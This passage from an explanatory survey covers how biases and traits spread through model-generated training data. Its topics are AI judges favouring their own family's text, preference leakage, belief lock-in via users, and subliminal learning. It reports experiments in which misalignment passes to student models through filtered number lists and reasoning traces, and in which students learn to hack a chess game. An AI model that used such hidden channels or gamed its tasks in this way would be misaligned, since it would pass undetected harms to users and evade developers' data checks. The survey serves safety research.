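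Later work studied rewards that depend on the model's own confidence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of the case where the reward is the model's log-probability for the response, as in the sharpening methods described earlier. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) shows how such rewards can go wrong by training a small Qwen model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, because it pushes the model towards its mistakes. The paper recommends separating the reward from the model's confidence so that the model can't keep confirming its own errors.

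### Measuring a judge's preference for its own text

Researchers often report that AI judges favour their own responses, but a strong model's responses may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for this by subtracting a "gold" judgment of each response's quality from the judge's score. Even then, a judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when a rival's was better. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the rival, and measured how often the judge voted for that. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. On a set of mathematics problems, this correction reduced Qwen2.5-72B's measured self-preference from 54.1% to 20.0%,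 and Llama-3.2-3B's from 30.6% to slightly below zero. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the self-preference measured by older methods remained.

Larger models tended to keep more of the remainder, which was clearest in general-knowledge questions, instruction-following and translation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after allowing for quality and differences between judges, though individual judges varied a lot.

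Family resemblance between judge and writer may matter more. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, with no judge assessing its own writing. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared how different judges treated the same family's responses. Qwen's responses, for example, got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A cruder comparison of how each judge treated different families would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi, the weakest family, almost neutral. The corrected figure for both is 7.6 points.

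Controlling for blind human judgments of quality did not shrink the family effect. Tokens in a related model's response were about twice as probable under the judge's own predictions, and controlling for this familiarity reduced the effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, since Awuni and colleagues did not vary familiarity while holding quality fixed.

These findings are compatible. Raw comparisons greatly exaggerate self-preference, but a small preference for familiar text remains under good controls. Roytburg and colleagues' correction might remove some of that preference if the substitute answers come from models in the judge's family. The average family effect of 6.7 points is larger than the 5-point preference in the pet-phrase example, which raised a phrase from 1% to half of all responses. The family effect would need many rounds with a similar judge to produce such a rise, and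 nobody has yet measured a run like that.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the output of a model related to the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For a pair of judges, the leakage score is the average percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the mean of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gave its own student 60% and the other judge gave that student 40%, the mean would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

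Li and colleagues varied the relationship between the data generator and the judge, using Mistral 7B students trained on GPT-4o or Gemini data:

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the training data for another Mistral model. The judge's preference reached the second student almost undiminished, even when the two stages used different prompts. But the result varied greatly with the choice of judges, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had a score close to zero. The score compares judges with each other, so a bias they share cancels out, and a score near zero doesn't prove that the two are unbiased.

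The judges identified their own students' responses no better than chance. But BERT, a much smaller model, learned to tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the teachers had clearly left detectable traces. In a follow-up, another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic cues, and the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were apparently responding to a familiar style even though they could not identify its source, so a developer can't rule out leakage by asking the judge whether it recognises a text.

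Teachers had a much stronger effect when they wrote the training data than when they only chose between pairs of responses for DPO, where the score was 5.2%. Leakage increased steadily with the share of the teacher's text in the training mix, and there was no safe threshold. It was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems.

### The loop through users

People who use a chatbot can pick up its opinions and then pass them back through their ratings and writing. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could entrench false beliefs. In their model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations and consults the AI, whose estimate comes from everybody's stated beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so they count the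 same evidence twice.

The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight λ₂. One trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number exceeds 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new observations add up only at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If the number is below 1, the group finds the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues point out that the weights probably shrink as the group grows, so a large user base does not guarantee lock-in.

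In a simulation of the loop, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people who consulted an "authority" about four questions from a Reddit debating forum. Opinions converged on one end of the scale in every case. This shows that the mechanism can work in language models told to defer to an authority, but it is weaker evidence about people.

Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what people wrote. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. Over the whole year, though, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. An analysis of the most active users pointed to a loss of diversity after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were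 statistically significant. An update changes many things at once, so the data can't show that training on users' beliefs caused the declines. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added the selection of outputs to this loop. In their mathematical model, users pick the outputs they like, the next model trains on the picks, and users' tastes drift towards what that model produces. Without outside reference data, the system can settle on any single kind of output that starts far enough ahead. If tastes were fixed, it would settle on whatever users liked best at the start. With enough reference data in every round, the system reaches the same mixed outcome wherever it began. Their experiments with image models and GPT-2 support the mathematics but assume, without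 testing, that tastes drift.

### What the usual remedies leave uncorrected

One remedy is to use judges unrelated to the model that wrote the data. This addresses family preference, but unrelated judges still make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The number of independent votes this amounts to is

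9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Checking each judge's overall agreement with people doesn't solve this either. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a good average can hide a particular quirk.

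Verifiable rewards replace the judge with an automatic test. This avoids a judge's preferences about prose, but leaves style and attitude unsupervised. A correct answer passes even if it mentions goblins for no reason. In *Echo Chamber*, a model trained with RL only on correct answers still ended up using one kind of quotation mark. Most questions about tone, tact or honesty have no automatic test.

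People can check responses without knowing which model wrote them. Yuan and colleagues rated responses to 50 prompts this way themselves, and they too preferred the later models. Blind rating prevents favouritism towards a named model, but the length of an answer can still influence raters, and they may share the grader's taste. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if raters favour responses that agree with the user, the learned reward will also favour agreement, and training will amplify that tendency.

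Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not a bias that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a shift in preference from 50% to 53%, which a reward model would probably learn if it recurred across many similar prompts. In the idealised reward-weighting formula with β = 0.1, that shift more than triples the odds of the favoured response. Human labels can still help to correct an AI judge. Li and colleagues recalibrated one using a separate set of examples, which reduced its bias towards related student models from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Telling the judge to be fair did not help.

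Raters who see one response at a time are also unlikely to notice a habit that is objectionable only because it is so common. OpenAI described a single "little goblin" as harmless, even charming. Its audit worked because it compared rewards across many outputs with and without a particular word. But someone had to suspect the word first, and "goblin" was included only because one researcher had happened to come across a few examples.

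## Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a trait passes to a student model through unrelated data, so nobody can trace it by searching the text for a word, as OpenAI could with the goblins. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026. In their best-known example, a model trained on lists of numbers developed a preference for owls.

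### The original experiments

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a language model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers. A typical request contains five numbers and asks for up to ten more, with at most three digits each.
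3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the requests and the remaining answers. The student never sees the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, each calling for a one-word answer.

Student models trained by a teacher model with a favourite animal or tree named it over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The control rules out the possibility that training on any list of numbers makes a model more likely to name that animal or tree.

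Cloud and colleagues also tried a misaligned teacher, one that gives malicious or harmful answers. Scientific American reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still gave more unethical and dangerous answers than before.

Two other versions used data closer to what developers train on. In one, the teacher wrote code. In the other, it wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The misaligned teacher's student became misaligned anyway, while students of aligned teachers did not. This version is the most worrying because DeepSeek and others also select reasoning data largely by checking the answers.

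Hints that the filters missed probably don't explain the transfer. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the trait in the data, showed a model the data in its prompt to see whether the trait appeared, and read many examples themselves, but none of these methods detected the trait reliably. Stronger evidence is that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained generally meaningful hints about owls, the Qwen2.5 student should have been able to pick them up too.

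The trait also failed to pass reliably through numbers between most of the GPT models that Cloud and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model, and they proved a theorem about small training steps that makes the same assumption. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, loosens this condition slightly to include "behaviourally matched" base models.

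The effect was inconsistent from the beginning. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* counts successes for 7 of the 18 animals in the original Qwen results. One of the researchers wrote in a comment on the LessWrong announcement, *Subliminal Learning*, that they could not get wealth-seeking to transfer. The researcher also wrote that a model trained on owl numbers might start to like other birds as well.

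### The dispute over LoRA and the optimiser

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on a narrow choice of training settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number sequences using LoRA at various ranks (a higher rank gives training more parameters to adjust). Before training, Qwen's answers contained "wolf" 8.9% of the time. After it was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The preference for "cat" transferred most strongly at rank 8, and the preference for "dolphin" did not transfer at any rank. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, did not transfer the preferences. On this view, developers who train all the weights have little reason to worry about the effect.

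The hump-shaped curve depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, but the lowest ranks need a much larger one with their kind of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and discarded settings that made the students incoherent. The hump disappeared, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

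Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning fails with this amount of data. But when Feng and colleagues used 500,000 different sequences, the preference for cats transferred strongly at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small data set didn't have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, the higher-rank students still showed a weaker preference for cats than students trained for two passes over 25,800 sequences.

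Feng and colleagues explain this in terms of regularisation, which covers any training choice that limits how freely a model can fit its data. A student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise them. More examples make memorising harder, but they don't make it harder to imitate the teacher in general, and imitating the teacher seems to pass on its love of cats. The researchers tested the idea by penalising large weight changes in a rank-256 student that had barely acquired the preference from 10,000 sequences. With the penalty, it liked cats about as much as a rank-8 student did, or more. This is awkward for developers, who often use such penalties to stop fine-tuning from changing a model in unexpected ways.

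Feng and colleagues reported results for each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so a developer who tuned for something else might see lower percentages.

Researchers have also disagreed about the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argued that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Nief and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't do this, worked about as well. The amount of data may explain the disagreement. Feng and colleagues trained two rank-8 students with SGD for 4,500 steps each. The preference transferred to the student trained on 100,000 different sequences, but not to the one trained on 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times.

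In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) combined the two conditions that had been thought to prevent transfer. They fully fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open model, with plain SGD, and the preference still transferred. Transfer therefore requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser, although both can make it much easier to produce.

### Dependence on the system prompt

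Nief and colleagues' other main finding, which has held up better, is that the trait often appears only when the student is tested with the system prompt used in training. Their rank-32 wolf student was trained with Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". It mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt, 12.9% with an empty prompt and 19.9% with one that identified it as ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues used the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results don't contradict this finding.

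The contrast was even greater for students trained under the ChatGPT prompt. At rank 8, they mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's. Training and testing with "Claude" in place of "Qwen" also strengthened the effect, which peaked at 75.8%. With a gibberish prompt, the effect never exceeded 10.8%. When the researchers switched on the learned weights only at the word "Qwen", most of the preference for cats and eagles returned.

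They take these results as evidence that subliminal learning is fragile and therefore an unreliable way to pass on a trait. That is reasonable for someone trying to transmit a trait, but the same fragility is a problem for an auditor. A student that mentions wolves in nearly every answer under one system prompt may, under another, appear to favor them less than the original model does, and the auditor may not know which prompt to use.

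Whether a student model shows the teacher's trait can also depend on the question. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests. The researchers recommend measuring both kinds of answer.

### Models that share less

Tang and colleagues tested the claim about shared base models more directly. They used small models that had been through pretraining only, from families whose members differ in known ways. Two Pythia models might have the same starting weights but have read their training data in a different order, for example. (The released models that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to share them, so the researchers had to retrain two.)

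Each teacher was first fine-tuned to prefer an animal, and students were then trained on that teacher's number sequences under many different settings. A run counted as successful only if the student gave the animal's name a higher probability as the next word than every control student did. The gains in this table are in percentage points over a matched control, and the median covers successful runs only.

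| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training data | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
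| OLMo: training data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Traits can transfer between different models, but the effect is usually tiny. When two Pythia models shared neither starting weights nor data order, 19% of runs succeeded, while chance would rarely produce more than about 2%. About nine in ten of all these different-model runs either failed or gained less than 0.8 points, whereas nearly half of the same-model runs gained more than 35.3 points.

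In Pythia, shared starting weights helped transfer more than shared data order did, as Cloud and colleagues' theory would suggest. In OLMo, they helped no more than shared training data, and possibly a little less. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after very long training, which also made the students worse at ordinary language. The OLMo students barely got worse at it, so their smaller gains may be a better guide to normal training.

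These results don't conflict much with the failures that Cloud and colleagues saw. Their comparisons between models used as few as five runs per setting, each with a different animal, which is enough to detect a jump from 12% to 60% but could easily miss an occasional gain of a percentage point or two.

Other work also suggests that most of the signal is specific to a model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' reported favourite animals without a teacher, by training the models on uniformly random numbers and excluding selected numbers from the training signal. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between versions of a model that differed only in random seed or data order.

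*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* compares two closely related models, a version of OLMo 3 tuned to follow instructions and another tuned to reason. The researchers extracted a steering vector for each trait, a direction added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. A vector from either version made the other version's number sequences easier to predict, although a version's own vector helped more. Vectors did not have this effect between model families.

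### Teaching ability and learning ability

Tang and colleagues found that swapping the teacher and student sometimes greatly changed the strength of transfer, even between models of the same size and architecture. To find out why, they tested copies of Pythia-160M saved at different points in its pretraining as both teacher and student.

A copy from step 85,000 was a fairly good teacher but a poor student. Both abilities generally improved with more pretraining, though not at the same time. A weak result between two copies of the same model therefore doesn't show that the model is harmless as a teacher, because the student may have learned poorly.

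The researchers also tested how much of the signal lies in number frequencies alone. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number at random according to those counts. This removed any connection between neighbouring numbers, or between a request and its answer. The artificial sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three versions of Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models.

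Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling numbers across all the answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, and concluded that the signal was in the sequences rather than in particular numbers. Where the signal is seems to depend on the model. In Pythia, the signal for a preference for dogs can consist largely of some numbers appearing slightly too often, which nobody would notice in a single list.

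### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text the student wrote, is a more realistic test than lists of numbers because several of the 2026 training recipes described earlier rely on it. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. Students then continued passages of ordinary text, and the researchers screened out passages and continuations that mentioned bears or used related words.

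The preference transferred in every condition, whether or not the models shared starting weights, data order or training data. Models trained from the same base had no consistent advantage. The preference also transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including larger Pythias and two generations of Qwen. In a related experiment, a few hundred different passages, reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did.

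This result is weaker evidence against the importance of a shared base model than it seems, because the data are not entirely unrelated to the trait. The text doesn't mention bears, but in the teacher's probabilities, words related to the chosen animal ranked among the ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's. When the researchers removed 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals from the training signal, transfer fell sharply. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

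Much of the effect is therefore ordinary learning from information that a text filter can't detect. A developer could reduce the effect by filtering the probabilities too, but would need to know which words to remove.

Testing the teacher's own behaviour beforehand would not have reliably predicted how much of its fondness for bears it would pass on. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each synthetic document to the beginning greatly reduced transfer, though the teacher remained about as fond of bears. Writing them in the first person also reduced transfer, even though it made the teacher fonder of bears.

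### Transfer through ordinary prose

Natural language can carry a preference from one model family to another. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a trait could pass through otherwise benign text regardless of which model wrote the text or which model trained on it. The trait also survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

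It is doubtful whether this is the same phenomenon. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the text keeps subtle traces of the preference, and that people and language-model judges can often identify the preference by reading the data. The post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* suggests that large concepts such as Catholicism have faint associations with particular words, and that these associations are similar in every model. In one of its examples, training on text from a pro-Stalin source could make a model love Lenin instead, which makes sense if the text conveys a general political leaning.

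A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* proposed keeping the name "subliminal learning" for effects that don't cross between models and calling the effect reported there "subtle generalization". The distinction is useful, but Tang and colleagues' results mean that whether an effect crosses between models can't be the only criterion. A better test is whether a patient reader could connect anything in the data to the trait.

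The prose version may matter more to developers, because nearly all of them train their models on model-written answers to ordinary questions, while few train on lists of random numbers.

### More complex traits

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that are harder to instil than a favourite animal, which a one-line prompt can produce. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in a string of words, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed anything about counting letters or spelling, which left 11,000 examples. Training a student on these examples raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. When the researchers restricted LoRA to the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

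The skill did not transfer to another model family. Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a conditional habit. Their teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of the others. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each number. A student that learned from the numbers alone needed 50 times as many sequences and never got above 17.0%.

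In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. Students trained on its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the control students. These students also learned from probabilities. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher tried to hack in at least half of theirs.

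The hardest task was to reproduce the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill no model could have learned in pretraining. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text acquired part of this skill, while those trained on the text alone learned only the format of the answers.

A trait can appear in a different medium from the training data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used only number sequences to pass animal preferences between models that handle both text and images. When they used the student model to interpret prompts for an image generator, the generator drew the preferred animal more often than before. Preferences for colours and styles did not carry over to the pictures.

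### How strong the effect is likely to be in practice

The original claim that teacher and student must share a base model has exceptions, but it remains a good rule of thumb for data unrelated to the trait. Training on numbers usually transfers a preference strongly between copies of one model and barely at all between unrelated models, and letter counting did not transfer between model families. The rule fails when the student sees the teacher's probabilities or when the text retains faint traces of the trait.

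In many real pipelines, the teacher and student models share a base model. DeepSeek fine-tuned the final version of R1 from the same base model as the models that had written most of its reasoning data. It used 800,000 examples, more than the 500,000 that were enough for subliminal learning with full fine-tuning in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Subliminal learning is much less likely from web pages written by other companies' chatbots, though those pages can pass on visible habits.

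Commercial training differs from the experiments in other ways that should weaken the effect. The students learned almost entirely from one teacher's output, usually in a single repetitive format, while a commercial data set mixes many sources and tasks. The teachers' traits were also extreme. Researchers told teachers to think about owls all the time, or pushed them to cheat in nearly every game. An accidental trait that shows up in a few responses out of a thousand would probably leave a much fainter signal. Tang and colleagues found that a weaker preference in the teacher usually meant less transfer through numbers.

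Dubiński and colleagues point out that realistic data might also strengthen transfer, because they are more plentiful and may overlap in meaning with the trait. They did not test this, and they say they haven't established how much the effect matters in production. A sensible guess is that strong traits can pass between successive models from the same base, that weak ones mostly fade, and that subliminal transfer between families is too small to matter compared with the effect of the text's explicit content. This guess is most likely to be too optimistic for on-policy distillation, which needs very little text and works across models.

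Whether a data set is safe may also depend on which model is trained on it. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, after training on the same 25,800 lists of numbers, one student model showed almost no preference for cats, while another named them in nearly nine out of ten answers.

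## How unrelated data can carry a trait

A student has to change its weights to imitate a teacher's lists of numbers. The same weights produce its answers about animals, so it isn't surprising that those answers change too. It is harder to explain why they move towards the teacher's favourite animal rather than another one.

### What shared starting weights guarantee

Cloud and colleagues' theorem covers the simplest case, in which a teacher and a student start from the same weights. The teacher acquires its trait in one small training step, which changes its weights by Δ. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. Cloud and colleagues prove that the student's step has a zero or positive inner product with Δ, so it can't move the student's weights against the teacher's update. Since Δ lowered the loss used to train the trait into the teacher, the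 student's step doesn't raise the student's loss on the trait, to a first approximation.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a closely related result. If squared error measures how well the student imitates the teacher, the argument takes three steps:

1. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, at the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ.
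2. One gradient step on the squared error changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate.
3. The inner product of this change with Δ is ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖². This is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative.

Suppose a model has two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the teacher's step was (0.3, 0.4). On the input (1, −1), the teacher's output is 0.1 lower than the student's, so the student's step is proportional to (−0.1, 0.1). The student's first weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product of (−0.1, 0.1) with the teacher's step is still positive, at −0.03 + 0.04 = 0.01. On the input (4, −3), the two outputs are identical, so the student's weights don't change.

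The theorem therefore doesn't determine how much of a trait will transfer, and the amount can be zero. It also doesn't rule out a student with different starting weights learning the trait, so the weak transfer that Tang and colleagues found between different models doesn't contradict it. A more awkward limit is that most of the animal experiments gave the teacher its preference with a system prompt, which leaves its weights identical to the student's, so there is no Δ. Real training also takes thousands of steps, and Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that the theorem doesn't cover the later ones.

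### Learning to read digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In Kitkana and Arora's version, the network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three spare ones that don't correspond to anything. The teacher learns to classify 50,000 images using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to match the teacher's three spare outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Its training data includes no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher. Across 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

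The spare outputs carry information because they are computed from the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. As the teacher learns digits, its hidden layers change, and the spare outputs shift with them. Training the student to match that shift changes its own hidden layers in a similar way, and its untrained digit outputs begin to work.

Li and colleagues checked this in a similar network. A student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, while one with different starting weights stayed at chance. The student still reached 73% when only the hidden layer could change, but it learned nothing about digits when only the weights of the spare outputs could change.

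Kitkana and Arora tested whether the theorem's explanation holds over a whole training run. At each step, they compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would most improve its digit reading. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.008, but the update helped slightly on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the helpful component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong causal evidence that many tiny improvements add up to a trait, but the network had only about 270,000 weights, far fewer than any modern language model.

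Random noise taught the student more than real digits did. Li and colleagues argue that noise exercises more of the network, so matching the teacher on noise constrains more of the student's hidden layers. They tested this idea on Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher biased towards cats, varying only the prompts that the teacher answered. Students named the cat as their favourite animal 91% of the time after training on answers to number prompts, 63% after gibberish and 34% after medical questions, compared with 3% without the teacher's bias. Gibberish should exercise at least as much of a language model as numbers do, so this can't be the whole explanation. The medical result may matter most to developers, because medical questions are an ordinary kind of training data and the rate was still about ten times the baseline.

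### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

The theorem doesn't identify which numbers carry a preference for owls. Bau Lab proposed that particular number tokens carry it because of how language models store their vocabulary. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand internal dimensions, so it can't represent every token independently. Some unrelated tokens are therefore "entangled", meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other.

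On this account, a teacher model with a preference for owls assigns a higher probability to "owl", which also raises the probability of an entangled number such as 087. The number then appears slightly more often in the teacher's lists. The student learns to write 087 more often, and its probability for "owl" rises as well.

Bau Lab tested the link without any training. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised its probability of naming the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. Similar prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in the matching teacher's lists. But when the researchers stopped an owl-loving GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, the success rate for transfer fell from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens evidently explain only part of the transfer.

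*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that Schrodi and colleagues then removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and the preference still transferred. The paper adds that a student trained by a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal. If training had only made the word "cat" more probable, the student would name it more often as both its favourite and its least favourite.

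*Was it owl a dream*, a blog post about one night's work on a small Llama model, raises another doubt. Telling the model to like an animal moved the scores of all number tokens by similar amounts, up for some animals and down for others. A uniform shift wouldn't change which numbers the model prefers, so some "entangled" numbers may just be at the top end of random variation. The author doesn't consider the result conclusive.

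Schrodi and colleagues proposed instead that the signal lies in "divergence tokens", the places in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. For example, after 693, 738, 556, an owl-loving teacher might write 347, while teachers that love cats or wolves would write 348. Only these positions give a student information about which teacher wrote the list. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, summarise the finding as a small fraction of tokens being responsible for most of the transfer. The finding convincingly locates the signal, but it doesn't explain why learning to write 347 should make a model fond of owls.

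### Steering-vector distillation

As a language model processes text, each layer updates a list of numbers called the residual stream. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the residual stream. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that one fixed vector captures most of this shift, and that the student learns to make a similar shift without the prompt.

The researchers measured both shifts on requests for numbers, x:

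teacher vector = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

student vector = average of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h is the original model's residual stream and h′ is the trained student's. During training, the student's shift became steadily more aligned with the teacher vector, while a control student's alignment stayed at about 0.1.

Alignment alone doesn't prove that the vectors cause anything, so the researchers added and removed them:

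| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher vector, while the teacher writes numbers | Students acquire the trait, although the teacher has no trait prompt | Transfer almost disappears, although the teacher still has its trait prompt |
| Student vector, while a model answers questions | The original model shows the trait without training | The student loses more than half of the trait |

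The results were similar for code and paraphrased text, and for a teacher that had learned to like cats through fine-tuning.

The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how well the teacher vector could make the original Qwen model prefer the animal, and how strongly students acquired the preference from numbers. The two correlated at 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's preferences, and students didn't acquire a preference for those animals. The peacock was an exception, because its vector worked well but students had not acquired the preference after the usual two passes through the data. They had after ten.

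Students learned even random vectors that the researchers had added to a teacher. These vectors had no visible effect on behaviour because they didn't correspond to any trait. So the numbers transmit a direction, which carries a trait only if it already corresponds to one in the model.

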